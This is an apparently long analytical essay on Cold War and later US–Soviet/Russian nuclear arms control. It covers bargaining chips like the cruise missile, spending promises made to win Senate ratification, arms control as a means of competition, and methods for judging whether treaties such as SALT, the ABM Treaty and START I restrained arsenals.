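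In January 1977 the Pentagon approved further work on every version of the cruise missile and added one launched from the ground. Jimmy Carter then cancelled the B-1 bomber, which made the air-launched missile more important. By June 1978, according to The New York Times as quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), the programme was becoming the most extensive and expensive in the Defense Department's history. The Soviet Union had been developing its own air-launched version, probably since 1975 or 1976 by Huisken's estimate.

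The cruise missile is perhaps the best candidate in this history for a weapon caused by arms control. Its sponsors wanted it for the talks and had no settled military use for it when they started. However, American designers had already concluded in 1971 and 1972 that a much better cruise missile was possible, so someone would probably have proposed one within a few years anyway. The United States eventually traded away the ground-launched version in the INF Treaty of 1987.

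The two cases suggest why bargaining chips are hard to trade. A rival will concede the most to stop a weapon that works well, but such a weapon also attracts the most supporters at home. Safeguard had few supporters in Congress, whereas the cruise missile had won support in the armed services, in Congress and among the allies before Moscow offered terms Kissinger could accept.

### Why some presidents pay more for consent

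Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain with a formal model why a president may have to pay for a treaty at home. Let *m* be the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military and *f* the share that its rival spends. Each American politician values money left for civilian uses, and also values a share of some international prize that depends on relative military effort. The politician's satisfaction is

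(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

where *g* is the weight placed on the prize. Hawks have a high *g*. The level of spending that suits a politician best works out at √(*gf*) − *f*. Suppose that the rival spends 0.10 and the United States spends 0.15. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 would prefer 0.10 and so wants to cut spending even if the rival does not. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 would prefer 0.20.

Most senators cannot judge for themselves whether the rival will keep its promises. They learn more from a hawk's endorsement than from a dove's signature, because a dove might sign a treaty even when expecting the rival to cheat. The president can get a hawk's endorsement by agreeing to military spending outside the treaty, and if the endorser is hawkish enough, other senators will believe the endorsement even when they know about the deal.

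The model partly supports the critics on the left. In the model, a very dovish president can sign a treaty with deeper cuts than a moderate dove would and still have a larger total military effort, because the very dovish president promises or funds more weapons to obtain the treaty. But the model assumes that doves use arms control as cover for cutting defence, which is the opposite of what those critics usually allege.

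The following table gives the main promises, with the Senate votes that Kreps and colleagues record.

| Agreement | Whose support the president needed | Main promise | Senate vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test ban, 1963 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff and hawkish senators | Four "safeguards", including continued underground tests | 80 to 19 |
| SALT I offensive limits, 1972 | Laird and the Joint Chiefs | Trident, the B-1 and a larger defence budget | 88 to 2 |
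| SALT II, 1979 | The Joint Chiefs and Senator Sam Nunn | About 4 percent growth in the defence budget | None |
| New START, 2010 | Senator Jon Kyl, then Senator Bob Corker | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernization | 71 to 26 |

### Underground tests after 1963

The Joint Chiefs, who head the American armed services, set four conditions for supporting the test ban: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly, and better means of detecting foreign tests. The State Department's *August 1963* summarizes their statement of 12 August 1963, which noted concerns about the treaty but supported ratification. In a letter dated 10 September, Kennedy (1963) wrote to the Senate's two party leaders, at their suggestion, to "dispel any fears or concerns" about his nuclear weapons policy.

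Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went further and told the Senate that the treaty could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground testing that remained legal, as Cameron describes. An American embassy report of 2 August records that McNamara privately assured Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, that the treaty had been possible only because of the West's growing military power, and that both countries should "continue to expand their forces". McNamara had a reason to stress this, because Adenauer was being asked to accept a treaty that would make a German bomb much harder to develop. Still, he was promising a military buildup under a treaty that the public had welcomed as a move away from building up arms.

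American nuclear testing continued after the 1963 treaty. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*, 54 percent of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after 1963. Those years make up slightly less than half of the period. Excluding the nearly three years from 1958 to 1961 when the United States suspended testing, the average annual rate was about the same before and after the treaty.

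These tests would almost certainly have happened even without the safeguards. The State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) shows that the Joint Chiefs had concluded in June that a ban on all tests was incompatible with national security unless it exempted small explosions and provided for on-site inspections. Without a treaty, the United States could have tested both underground and in the air. But the safeguards made underground testing one of the terms that had won the Joint Chiefs' support. A later president who wanted to slow testing would have to go back on those terms, and this may have made the complete ban that Myrdal wanted harder to obtain.

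### Trident and the defence budget

In 1972 Laird and the Joint Chiefs made a last-minute demand for new weapons that Nixon already wanted. The administration promised to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1, which Kissinger later said it was "determined to do anyway". The archives support this for Trident. Nixon had discussed a new submarine with his aides in October 1971, and he requested additional Trident money before he signed SALT I. The navy had planned the submarine for the 1980s, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes*, and accelerating the program would bring it forward to 1978 or 1979.

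Nixon's intentions are only part of the answer, because Congress had to provide the money. According to a critique of SALT I reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), Laird and the Joint Chiefs called the agreements acceptable only with vigorous research, modernization and funding for both Trident and the B-1. A senator who wanted SALT I but disliked the Trident submarine therefore had a reason to vote for Trident too. SALT I may have helped get Trident through Congress sooner, which is more plausible than that it created the programme.

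Congress was reluctant to fund new weapons. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs, Kissinger recalls that the defence budget rose by only about 5 percent after SALT I and the ceasefire in Vietnam, and that every new weapon met objections. He also recalls that Nixon consistently chose the highest budget the Pentagon offered, which makes it hard to see the increase as a concession on Nixon's part.

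Nixon conceded little to conservative Republicans in the Senate, who, as Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig put it, "have nowhere else to go". He conceded more to Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, by backing an amendment that called for equal numbers in the next treaty. This had no drawback in 1972, but it probably contributed to the high equal ceiling agreed at Vladivostok.

Carter had a harder time with SALT II. On 2 August 1979, Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters, and two colleagues wrote to ask him for real increases in defence spending of at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter had requested 3 percent and publicly resisted going higher. Three other senators had already urged him not to violate the spirit of SALT by increasing weapons the treaty did not cover. On 12 December, Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan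 later that month, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a significant increase in the defence budget was needed to obtain both SALT agreements. This fits SALT II much better than SALT I, because Carter promised money he had not wanted to spend. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would probably have pushed the budget up even if Senator Sam Nunn had not asked for an increase.

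### New START's $85 billion

When Barack Obama sent New START to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion for modernization, largely for the laboratories and factories that maintain and produce nuclear warheads. He was anticipating the demands of Senator Jon Kyl, whom Republicans had effectively appointed to negotiate on the treaty. Administration officials had at least thirty exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010. After Republicans made large gains in the midterm elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the ten-year total to about $85 billion.

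Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer open and found another endorser in Corker, a Republican from Tennessee. Obama also assured the Senate that the treaty would not limit missile defence and that the United States was proceeding with a system in Europe.

Kreps and colleagues compare New START with George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, which had broadly similar terms but passed without a vote against it and without a comparable concession from Bush. The president's reputation was not the only difference, since relations with Russia had worsened by 2010 and New START had new inspection rules for senators to examine. But Republican senators openly doubted that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons would bargain hard to protect the existing US arsenal.

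The United States would have spent some of the $85 billion without New START. Obama agreed that the weapons complex needed modernizing, though he said these funds went beyond the commitment he would have preferred. The $4.1 billion, about 5 percent of the original offer, is easier to attribute to the search for votes because he added it late in the bargaining. The amount promised to win votes was therefore between $4.1 billion and $85 billion, and was more than $4.1 billion if the first offer was already generous. Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

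### Whether the payments were worth it

Defenders of these bargains say that the limits were worth more than the concessions. That case is easiest to make for SALT I, because Nixon already wanted most of what he gave the generals. New START's inspections lasted until 2020. If they cost an extra $4.1 billion over ten years, they were cheap by the standards of nuclear spending, but if they cost $85 billion, that is much less clear. SALT II never entered into force, although both sides stayed broadly within its limits for several years.

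The Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered during the ratification debates. Kreps and colleagues consider this consistent with a shared understanding that arms control will stimulate military efforts elsewhere. Myrdal would have recognized that understanding, but the lack of objection also suggests that the spending did not make the agreements unacceptable to the other side.

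A different defence follows from Cameron's argument that new American weapons reassured allies. American officials had told those allies that the United States was ahead in quality, and Seymour Weiss of the State Department objected that officials "can't now say that that doesn't make any difference". If an ally had lost confidence and built its own bomb, the Non-Proliferation Treaty might have collapsed.

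In the 1960s McNamara thought that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon acquire nuclear weapons: China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. West Germany, Japan and Australia, the three with formal American alliances, never built them. Of the other five, all but Sweden did. This pattern fits Cameron's argument that American protection discouraged proliferation, but it does not show that Trident or the B-1 was necessary to that protection. The United States also kept a large army in West Germany, and historians still dispute whether Bonn seriously wanted a bomb.

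## Arms control as a way of competing

According to historians who have worked through the American records of the SALT and START talks, many of the officials who ran the negotiations wanted to limit the weapons that the Soviet Union was good at building and to stay free to improve the ones that the United States was good at building. For these officials, that freedom was part of the reason to sign a treaty. The high ceilings and the promises to senators may therefore have been more than concessions that governments accepted to get agreements they wanted for other reasons.

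### Disarmament, stability and advantage

In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer sorts the aims of arms control into disarmament, stability and advantage, and connects each to a theory of why wars start.

| Purpose | What causes war | What a treaty should do | A common objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disarmament | Arms industries, armed services and the attitudes they encourage | Weaken those interests step by step | Political quarrels may create the arms industries |
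| Stability | Weapons that reward striking first | Limit those weapons permanently | Few weapons are clearly stabilizing or destabilizing |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep peaceful states ahead, for as long as the treaty helps | Scholars disagree about which states are aggressive and whether a military lead deters them |

Myrdal belongs in the first row and Schelling in the second. Maurer thinks the third shouldn't be dismissed as cynicism. If some governments start wars and others don't, a treaty that restrains the dangerous ones makes war less likely. But nearly every government considers itself peaceful, so officials in Moscow could make the same argument.

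A rival might sign a treaty designed to put it behind because it misjudges the terms, or because its leader needs the popularity that a treaty brings. Sometimes each side gains something different. In 1922 the United States got a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleships, and Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. The two sides may also disagree about how a technology will develop. This partly answers Gray, since hostile governments can accept limits that matter if each expects to come out ahead.

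### The Nixon administration

Henry Kissinger told Richard Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, wanted to stop missile defences because they thought them destabilizing. But Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to produce a much better system than the Soviet one, and at first insisted on all twelve planned Safeguard sites.

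By the autumn of 1969 Laird and Packard realized that Congress would not pay for twelve missile-defence sites. They then supported a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress was willing to fund. Laird and Packard changed their minds again when senators seemed more willing to pay to defend missile silos, and in 1971 the Pentagon wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. It next wanted to put thousands of small interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept only its system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

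The ABM Treaty still contained much that Laird and Packard wanted. It allowed research and some testing, and it let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause the Soviet delegation thought unnecessary. Smith could support the treaty for what it stopped in 1972, and Laird for what the United States might build later. Although some of its backers had competitive motives, the treaty restrained both countries for 30 years before the United States withdrew.

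Satellites and radar could probably detect flight tests of MIRVs, but after a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried, so a ban had to come early. In 1969 Smith proposed that both sides "stop where we are", which would have frozen launchers and banned both missile defences and MIRVs. According to Kieninger, Smith's agency calculated that 400 of the largest Soviet missiles, with eight warheads each, could threaten the Minuteman force with 3,200 warheads. Two members of Kissinger's staff came to support the plan, and for a few months even Laird agreed that a MIRV ban was in the American interest. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviet Union.

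Congress still wanted a ban, so in April 1970 the White House offered one on terms it expected Moscow to refuse. The offer required on-site inspections and prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, which suited the United States because it had been testing since 1968. The Soviet Union, several years behind, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, without inspections. Each proposal would have let the country making it continue the work it most needed to do.

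Smith had warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In June 1972 Kissinger presented much the same result to senators as an achievement. He said SALT I had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. The agreement also did not limit accuracy. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, quotes Laird telling Nixon that the agreement allowed the United States to make Minuteman "even more accurate" at "a very small price".

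The offer of April 1970 is some of the best evidence for the charge that arms control provided cover. The White House made a proposal it did not want Moscow to accept, in order to satisfy legislators who might otherwise have obstructed MIRVs. A sincere offer might still have failed, since the Soviet delegation had not raised MIRVs in the first talks and its own proposal was hardly more serious. Kissinger also had a strategic reason to keep MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes him calling them "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers", at a time when Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year.

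Kieninger calls the decision a mistake even by Nixon and Kissinger's standards. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974, on larger missiles, and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Kissinger was soon defending his agreements against critics who said he had given away American superiority. Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* quotes his outburst in 1974: "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" But the American lead lasted longer than his critics knew. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, Soviet engineers struggled to make their MIRVs accurate enough to destroy silos, and Washington did not realize it.

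### Brendan Green on why leaders went on competing

By the time SALT began, each superpower could probably destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, this should have made more weapons useless and arms control easy. Supporters of the theory usually blame the military, defence contractors and members of Congress for pushing leaders into an arms race. The political scientist Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders wanted to compete and had reasons to.

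Green summarized those reasons in a *Book Review Roundtable* that Thomas Mahnken introduced in 2021. First, two governments can both believe they are defending the existing order, as in Berlin, so neither can count on the other to back down. Second, technology may make a secure force vulnerable. Third, a government that wrongly thinks it is ahead may take more risks in a crisis than one that correctly believes in a stalemate, so each side has to care what the other believes. Green adds that American officials thought their political system was better at inventing weapons than at paying for large numbers of them. It therefore made sense for them to seek limits on numbers but not on technology.

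If Green is right, presidents and their advisers wanted to keep competing from the start, so there was no sincere effort at restraint for the arms lobby to spoil. The historian Jayita Sarkar objected that he had neglected the companies that made the weapons. Green replied that he had looked for their influence on presidents and Congress and found little.

Scott Sagan of Stanford thought Green exaggerated how far civilians controlled the military. Presidents had asked for war plans that could spare Soviet cities, but in the 1980s officials discovered that planners had defined "city" so oddly that an attack meant to spare cities would have destroyed them. Green answered that this fitted his argument, because officers were attached to their old plan for all-out war and it was civilians who wanted more ways to fight. This is a good answer about motives, but it also means that a president's instructions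 are poor evidence of what American forces would have done.

Sagan also pointed out that theorists of the nuclear revolution were telling governments how to behave and had always admitted that governments didn't listen. Green replied that these theorists assumed there was no rational alternative, and that he had found one. But leaders can have reasons for competing and still be wrong to do it. In *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, Perkovich (2021) finds that American competition had almost no effect on Vietnam, the 1973 Middle East war or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, and Perkovich sees no sign that this moved the Soviet leaders.

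Green doesn't claim that the United States ever escaped the stalemate. He thinks competition brought smaller benefits, such as reassuring allies and making the Soviet Union spend money inefficiently. Jasen Castillo, another reviewer, suspected that the arms race would have been much less intense if Washington had not promised to defend Europe with nuclear weapons. Green shows fairly convincingly that leaders chose to compete, but the evidence that competing was worthwhile is much weaker.

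One of Sagan's examples also complicates the left's critique. The United States became so good at hunting Soviet submarines that many withdrew from American coasts to waters nearer home. The ability to hunt them was a counterforce ability, but their withdrawal gave American bombers more time to take off if an attack came. Green conceded that competitive policies can have stabilizing results.

### How Reagan redefined stability

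James Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) follows the competitive approach through the START talks. The Soviet Union kept most of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States kept only about a quarter of its warheads on them. A definition of stability that treated those missiles as the main danger would therefore require far more of Moscow.

Ronald Reagan began using the word "stability" in spring 1982, as the freeze campaign grew. He had not mentioned it when he proposed START the previous November. Alexander Haig, his secretary of state, told him in April 1982 that a dramatic proposal would reverse the peace movement's momentum and "put you on the side of the Angels". Haig later added that a proposal was necessary to get the defence budget through Congress. On 9 May Reagan called for deep cuts in "the most destabilizing nuclear systems", by which he meant ballistic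 missiles, especially the largest land-based ones. Forsberg's campaign therefore influenced the administration, which responded with a new way of justifying its weapons.

The MX shows how useful this was. In December 1982 the House of Representatives refused to pay for producing the missile. Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, which recommended 100 MX missiles, a small mobile missile and arms reductions as a single package. The commission called the MX stabilizing because it could destroy Soviet silos, and the small missile stabilizing because it would be hard to destroy. Congress accepted a reduced version of the package in exchange for what Cameron considers mostly cosmetic changes to the American negotiating position. The MX was no less vulnerable by the second vote, so the offer of arms control, along with the small missile, probably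 persuaded Congress to approve it. This is stronger evidence than Cohn had that such language could help get a weapon built.

Soviet negotiators saw that American appeals to stability were aimed at Soviet forces. One general said the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, more or less agreed when he told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." The United States also wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles, which Schelling's theory would favour because an attacker can't easily find them. American officials privately admitted that these missiles were probably more survivable than ones in silos, but objected that the United States had no effective way to target them.

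### What START I cut and what it spared

The table compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the treaty they signed in July 1991.

| Weapon | American position | Soviet position | What START I did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Cut more deeply than other weapons | No special cuts | Halved the SS-18 force from 308 to 154 and banned new heavy types |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban if the range exceeds 600 km | Allowed them under generous counting rules |
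| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban if the range exceeds 600 km | Left them to separate declarations of up to 880 nuclear missiles each, without inspection |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed up to 1,100 warheads on them |
| Missile defences and space weapons | No new limits | New limits as a condition for offensive cuts | Added no limits |

The Soviet Union clearly prevailed only on mobile missiles, and even there it had to accept bases so small that the missiles became easier to track.

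The counting rules mattered almost as much as the cuts. The treaty nominally limited each side to 6,000 warheads. It counted the first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles as carrying 10 each, although a B-52 could carry 20, so 3,000 missiles could count as only 1,500 warheads. A bomber without cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it held. By a Soviet estimate, the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Crowe admitted that he was "not sure" he could explain why Moscow had agreed to the rule on bombs.

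Cameron rules out ignorance as the reason the Soviets accepted the treaty's terms. Mikhail Gorbachev followed the talks closely and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". But he thought small advantages were meaningless when either country could destroy the other, and he wanted to spend less on the military. Experts in his Foreign Ministry believed that silo-based missiles with many warheads were a liability and were glad to move towards mobile missiles and submarines. The Soviet air force liked the generous rules for cruise missiles because it hoped to get more of them. By the summer of 1991, with a summit of rich countries approaching in London, Gorbachev also needed Western money. He kept describing the treaty in terms of parity and stability, which helped him save face.

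Cameron concludes that both governments used "strategic stability" to justify what they already wanted, and that the United States prevailed because it could hold out longer. This is a convincing account of the negotiations, but it doesn't settle whether the treaty made war less likely. Cameron accepts that any treaty designed for stability would have had good reason to cut the SS-18, which was both a threat to silos and a tempting target. He objects to singling it out while the United States remained free to put more accurate missiles on its submarines. Colin Powell, Crowe's successor, said that with better weapons the United States could cover about the same targets as before. The American arsenal could therefore shrink under START I without losing much of its counterforce ability. The Soviet Union had fewer missiles that it might feel pressure to fire early, but those still in silos faced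 a growing threat.

Not every weapon the Americans protected turned out to matter. For years they had refused to let START limit sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles. Two months after signing the treaty, President Bush withdrew those missiles from regular service as part of his unilateral cuts.

### The same history as advice

Drawing on this record, Maurer argued in 2018 that American officials should again use arms control to slow rivals in areas where those rivals are strong, and that this might apply to artificial intelligence, among other technologies. He defended the INF Treaty to sceptical conservatives by arguing that it banned missiles on land and left the United States free to exploit its lead at sea and in the air. Green thinks people who want less competition should stop worrying about the size of arsenals and limit counterforce technology, and that the United States would probably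 also have to give up some of its commitments to allies.

This kind of strategy works less well once the other side recognizes it. Maurer himself says early American proposals failed because they were too transparent. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, the United States would have kept its bombs until some later date while nobody else could build any. Since New START, Russia has wanted the next treaty to cover missile defences, space weapons and conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces. Cameron suggests Moscow was trying to recover what Gorbachev had conceded. If so, the advantages the United States won in START I made a successor to New START harder to negotiate.

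## Whether buildups would have been larger without arms control

*Negotiating Primacy* explains why both governments accepted START I, but not how many weapons they would have had without it. An agreement's effect on an arsenal is the difference between what a government built and what it would have built without the agreement, which nobody can observe. Norris and Cochran estimate that the Soviet Union had about 2,550 long-range warheads in 1972 and 11,500 in 1989. The recorded growth is the same whether the SALT agreements reduced the buildup by 2,500 warheads, because the Soviet Union would otherwise have had 14,000, or increased it by 1,500, because it would otherwise have had 10,000.

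According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the American aim in SALT was to slow the increase in weapons and eventually halt it. The negotiators did not expect totals to fall, so a rising Soviet total does not prove that they failed. A falling total is also hard to attribute to arms control, because the American stockpile began to shrink after 1967, when no agreement limited it.

### Four ways to estimate the difference

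To estimate how large a buildup would have been without arms control, historians can compare the forces a government built with its earlier plans or with its rival's forecasts. Plans usually overstate what would have been built, because armed services ask for more than legislatures will pay for. Forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Around 2021, US Strategic Command, which runs the American long-range nuclear forces, predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that this increase has not happened. No treaty limits those weapons, but if the two governments had signed one in 2021, the gap between the forecast and the outcome would now look like proof that the treaty had worked.

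Another method compares the weapons a treaty limited with the ones it didn't. Suppose a government would have built 100 missiles and 100 bombers. A treaty limits it to 60 missiles, and the government spends part of the savings on 30 extra bombers. It ends up with 70 more bombers than missiles, which makes the treaty look very effective, but its total has fallen by only 10. The comparison also overstates a treaty's effect when negotiators choose to limit weapons that both sides have finished building.

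Cuts that governments make without a treaty are also useful evidence, since they show how far budgets and better relations can reduce arsenals by themselves. Defenders of arms control can reply that earlier negotiations made such cuts possible, which is hard to refute.

Finally, if forces grow sharply after a limit lapses, the limit was probably holding them down. But missiles and submarines take years to build, so the growth may come late. Treaties also tend to end when relations are bad, and bad relations could cause a buildup whether or not a treaty existed.

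### Whether each side was reacting to the other

An agreement prevents more weapons if rivals build in response to each other. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, Robert McNamara said that U.S. and Soviet actions "trigger reactions on the other side". He added that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large nuclear force. In *Mad Momentum Redux?*, an essay that defends the nuclear treaties, Miller and Arbatov credit this speech with prompting the SALT talks, though Perkovich credits the letter Johnson had sent to Kosygin eight months earlier.

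Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, had put this idea into equations before the Second World War. In a simplified version, let *U* and *S* be the American and Soviet forces:

*U* = *u* + *rS* and *S* = *s* + *rU*

Here *u* and *s* are the numbers of missiles the United States and the Soviet Union would each want if the other had none, and *r* is the number of missiles each adds for every missile the other has. If the United States lowers *u* by 100, its own force eventually falls by 100/(1 − *r*²), and the Soviet force falls by *r* times that amount.

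| Strength of reaction (*r*) | Fall in the American force | Fall in the Soviet force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 222 |

If neither country reacts to the other's cuts, cancelling 100 missiles means 100 fewer missiles. If both react strongly, it means 500 fewer between them, because each cut gives the other side a reason to cut again.

Political scientists have fitted equations of this kind to American and Soviet military budgets since the 1970s without agreeing on the size of *r*. Two forces can grow together because both governments acquire the same technology, or because a crisis alarms them both. The Soviet budget was also secret, so the studies had to rely on American estimates. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military, mainly because it had decided that Soviet industry was less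 efficient than it had thought, not because the Soviet Union had acquired more weapons.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested part of McNamara's argument in 1974. He compared the Pentagon's published forecasts from the 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. His finding counts against the idea that the United States kept building in those years because it exaggerated the threat. It doesn't refute McNamara on the start of the decade, when Washington feared a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist.

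The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), Colin Gray's institute, rejects the action-reaction account more broadly. It argues that historical facts almost always contradict the charge that the United States drove the arms race, and that American programmes since the 1960s responded to what opponents did. It also notes that Gray called his 1976 book *The Soviet-American Arms Race*, putting the Soviet Union first. But if American programmes responded to Soviet ones, then *r* was well above zero for the United States, and a treaty that really restrained Moscow would have reduced American forces as well. The institute's argument therefore works better against unilateral American restraint than against arms control.

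In his speech, McNamara also offered a competing explanation, a "mad momentum" by which any new weapon that works well attracts pressure to buy far more of it than prudence requires. A government under this pressure would keep building even if its rival stopped. A treaty could still help by banning the weapon before anyone had tested it, as Smith had wanted to do with MIRVs, but a treaty that only made the rival less threatening would not help.

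Some sceptics expect arms control agreements to make the American public relax and stop paying for defence. The cases that Carnesale and Haass compared in 1987 pointed instead towards higher spending. Trachtenberg, a critic of the treaties, agrees that they did not reduce military budgets, and counts this as a failure because supporters had promised savings. The finding is reasonably secure for the Cold War, but it does not show that the agreements caused the spending. They could have done so, for example, through the promises that presidents made to generals and senators.

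### The ABM Treaty

In 1974 a protocol reduced the ABM Treaty's allowance from two sites to one. On paper, the treaty removed eleven of the twelve planned Safeguard sites, but Congress would never have paid for all twelve, since it would not keep even the one that the treaty permitted. The United States finished only one site, in North Dakota, and the House of Representatives voted to close it in October 1975, a day after it became fully operational.

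The treaty probably mattered more in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan wanted a shield against Soviet missiles and Congress was more willing to fund one. Bunn says that Reagan tried to undo the treaty but that this proved politically impossible. The technology was far from ready, so the treaty may have done more to prevent tests and early deployments than to prevent a working shield.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend the country against long-range missiles, fewer than half the 100 that the treaty would have allowed at one site. The treaty would not, however, have allowed a defence of the whole country. It limited only defences against long-range missiles, so it would not necessarily have stopped the regional systems in Europe and Asia that Russia and China believe could threaten their own long-range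 missiles. Golden Dome, the shield partly based in space that Donald Trump wants to build, would depart much further from what the treaty allowed.

Supporters in 1972 also expected the treaty to slow the growth of offensive forces, since neither side would need extra warheads to get through the other's defences. Trachtenberg points out that the Soviet long-range arsenal instead roughly quadrupled by the late 1980s. Paul Doty, a defender of arms control, had noticed the problem by 1975, writing that the opportunity to stop multiplying forces "has not been grasped" because both sides had turned to putting more warheads on their missiles.

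This is strong evidence against a simple version of McNamara's theory, in which Soviet leaders built missiles mainly to overcome American defences. It is weaker evidence that the treaty had no effect on offensive forces. If the United States had deployed 1,000 interceptors and the Soviet Union had added two warheads for each, the Soviet Union would have had 2,000 more warheads than it did. The treaty would then have prevented a large buildup, even though a larger one, with other causes, visibly went ahead.

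Since 2002, Russia has responded to American missile defences more by changing the kinds of weapons it builds than by increasing their number. Its deployed long-range forces stayed near or below New START's limits, but it developed a glider that manoeuvres in flight, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia's modernization is partly an attempt to compensate for American missile defence, which Russian leaders have long believed could one day weaken their ability to retaliate. Miller and Arbatov note that some senior Russian officers and industry officials consider the American system negligible against Russian forces. Vladimir Putin may therefore have exaggerated the threat to justify weapons he wanted anyway. But the pattern suggests that studies of only totals or budgets will miss some of the reaction.

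### The SALT limits and Reagan's decision to drop them

SALT I may have kept some Soviet submarines from being built. The United States estimated that Soviet shipyards could produce enough modern missile submarines to exceed the agreement's limit by 18 to 23. Each would have carried 12 to 16 missiles, so the difference is roughly 220 to 370 launchers, which is closer to a maximum than a best guess. The number of American launchers was not growing, and there is no sign that the agreement reduced it.

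The offensive limits expired in October 1977, and both governments said they would keep observing them while they negotiated SALT II. Neither rushed to build launchers, and by then both were more interested in adding warheads.

SALT II provides a better test because one party openly abandoned it. The treaty allowed each side a combined total of 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. In 1985 Reagan dismantled an old Poseidon submarine to make room for a new Trident. In May 1986 he announced that the treaty would no longer determine American decisions. He retired two more Poseidon submarines anyway, on military and economic grounds, which left the United States with 1,190 MIRVed missiles and room under the limit for 130 bombers with cruise missiles. That November the United States exceeded the limit by one when the air force put a 131st bomber into service.

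The two countries' total numbers of missiles and bombers hardly changed:

| | November 1978 | September 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American delivery vehicles | 2,284 | 2,246 |
| Soviet delivery vehicles | 2,504 | 2,500 |

The two governments declared these figures for SALT II and START I. The counting rules differed somewhat, but not enough to hide a large buildup. Nearly four years after Reagan dropped the limits, neither country had more delivery vehicles than before. The Senate's failure to approve SALT II may have mattered more than Reagan's decision. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to remove 254 delivery vehicles by the end of 1981, which it evidently never did.

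Defenders of SALT II often pointed to the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18. The treaty limited it to ten warheads, and American officials thought it could carry considerably more. With 14 on each of its 308 SS-18s, the Soviet Union would have had another 1,232 warheads. The fear was reasonable in 1979, but after 1986 the Soviet Union left the number at ten, and the thousands of additional warheads that supporters had warned about did not appear. The Soviet Union had said it would keep observing the treaty for the time being, and it was negotiating START, so it may have held back to help secure the next agreement. It may also have had all the warheads it wanted.

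### START I and the cuts of 1991

START I looks much more successful than SALT when judged by the arsenals before and after it. The United States and the Soviet Union each declared more than 10,000 long-range warheads in 1990, and the treaty limited them to 6,000. But the counting rules made the real reduction much smaller, as Bunn had predicted, though he did expect Soviet missile warheads to be truly halved. The Congressional Budget Office, which Trachtenberg quotes, estimated that the cuts were only about half as large as the 50 percent cut Reagan and Gorbachev had envisioned in 1986.

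Even these smaller cuts might have happened without START I, because the Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it. Russia could not have afforded to replace all the missiles and submarines it inherited as they wore out.

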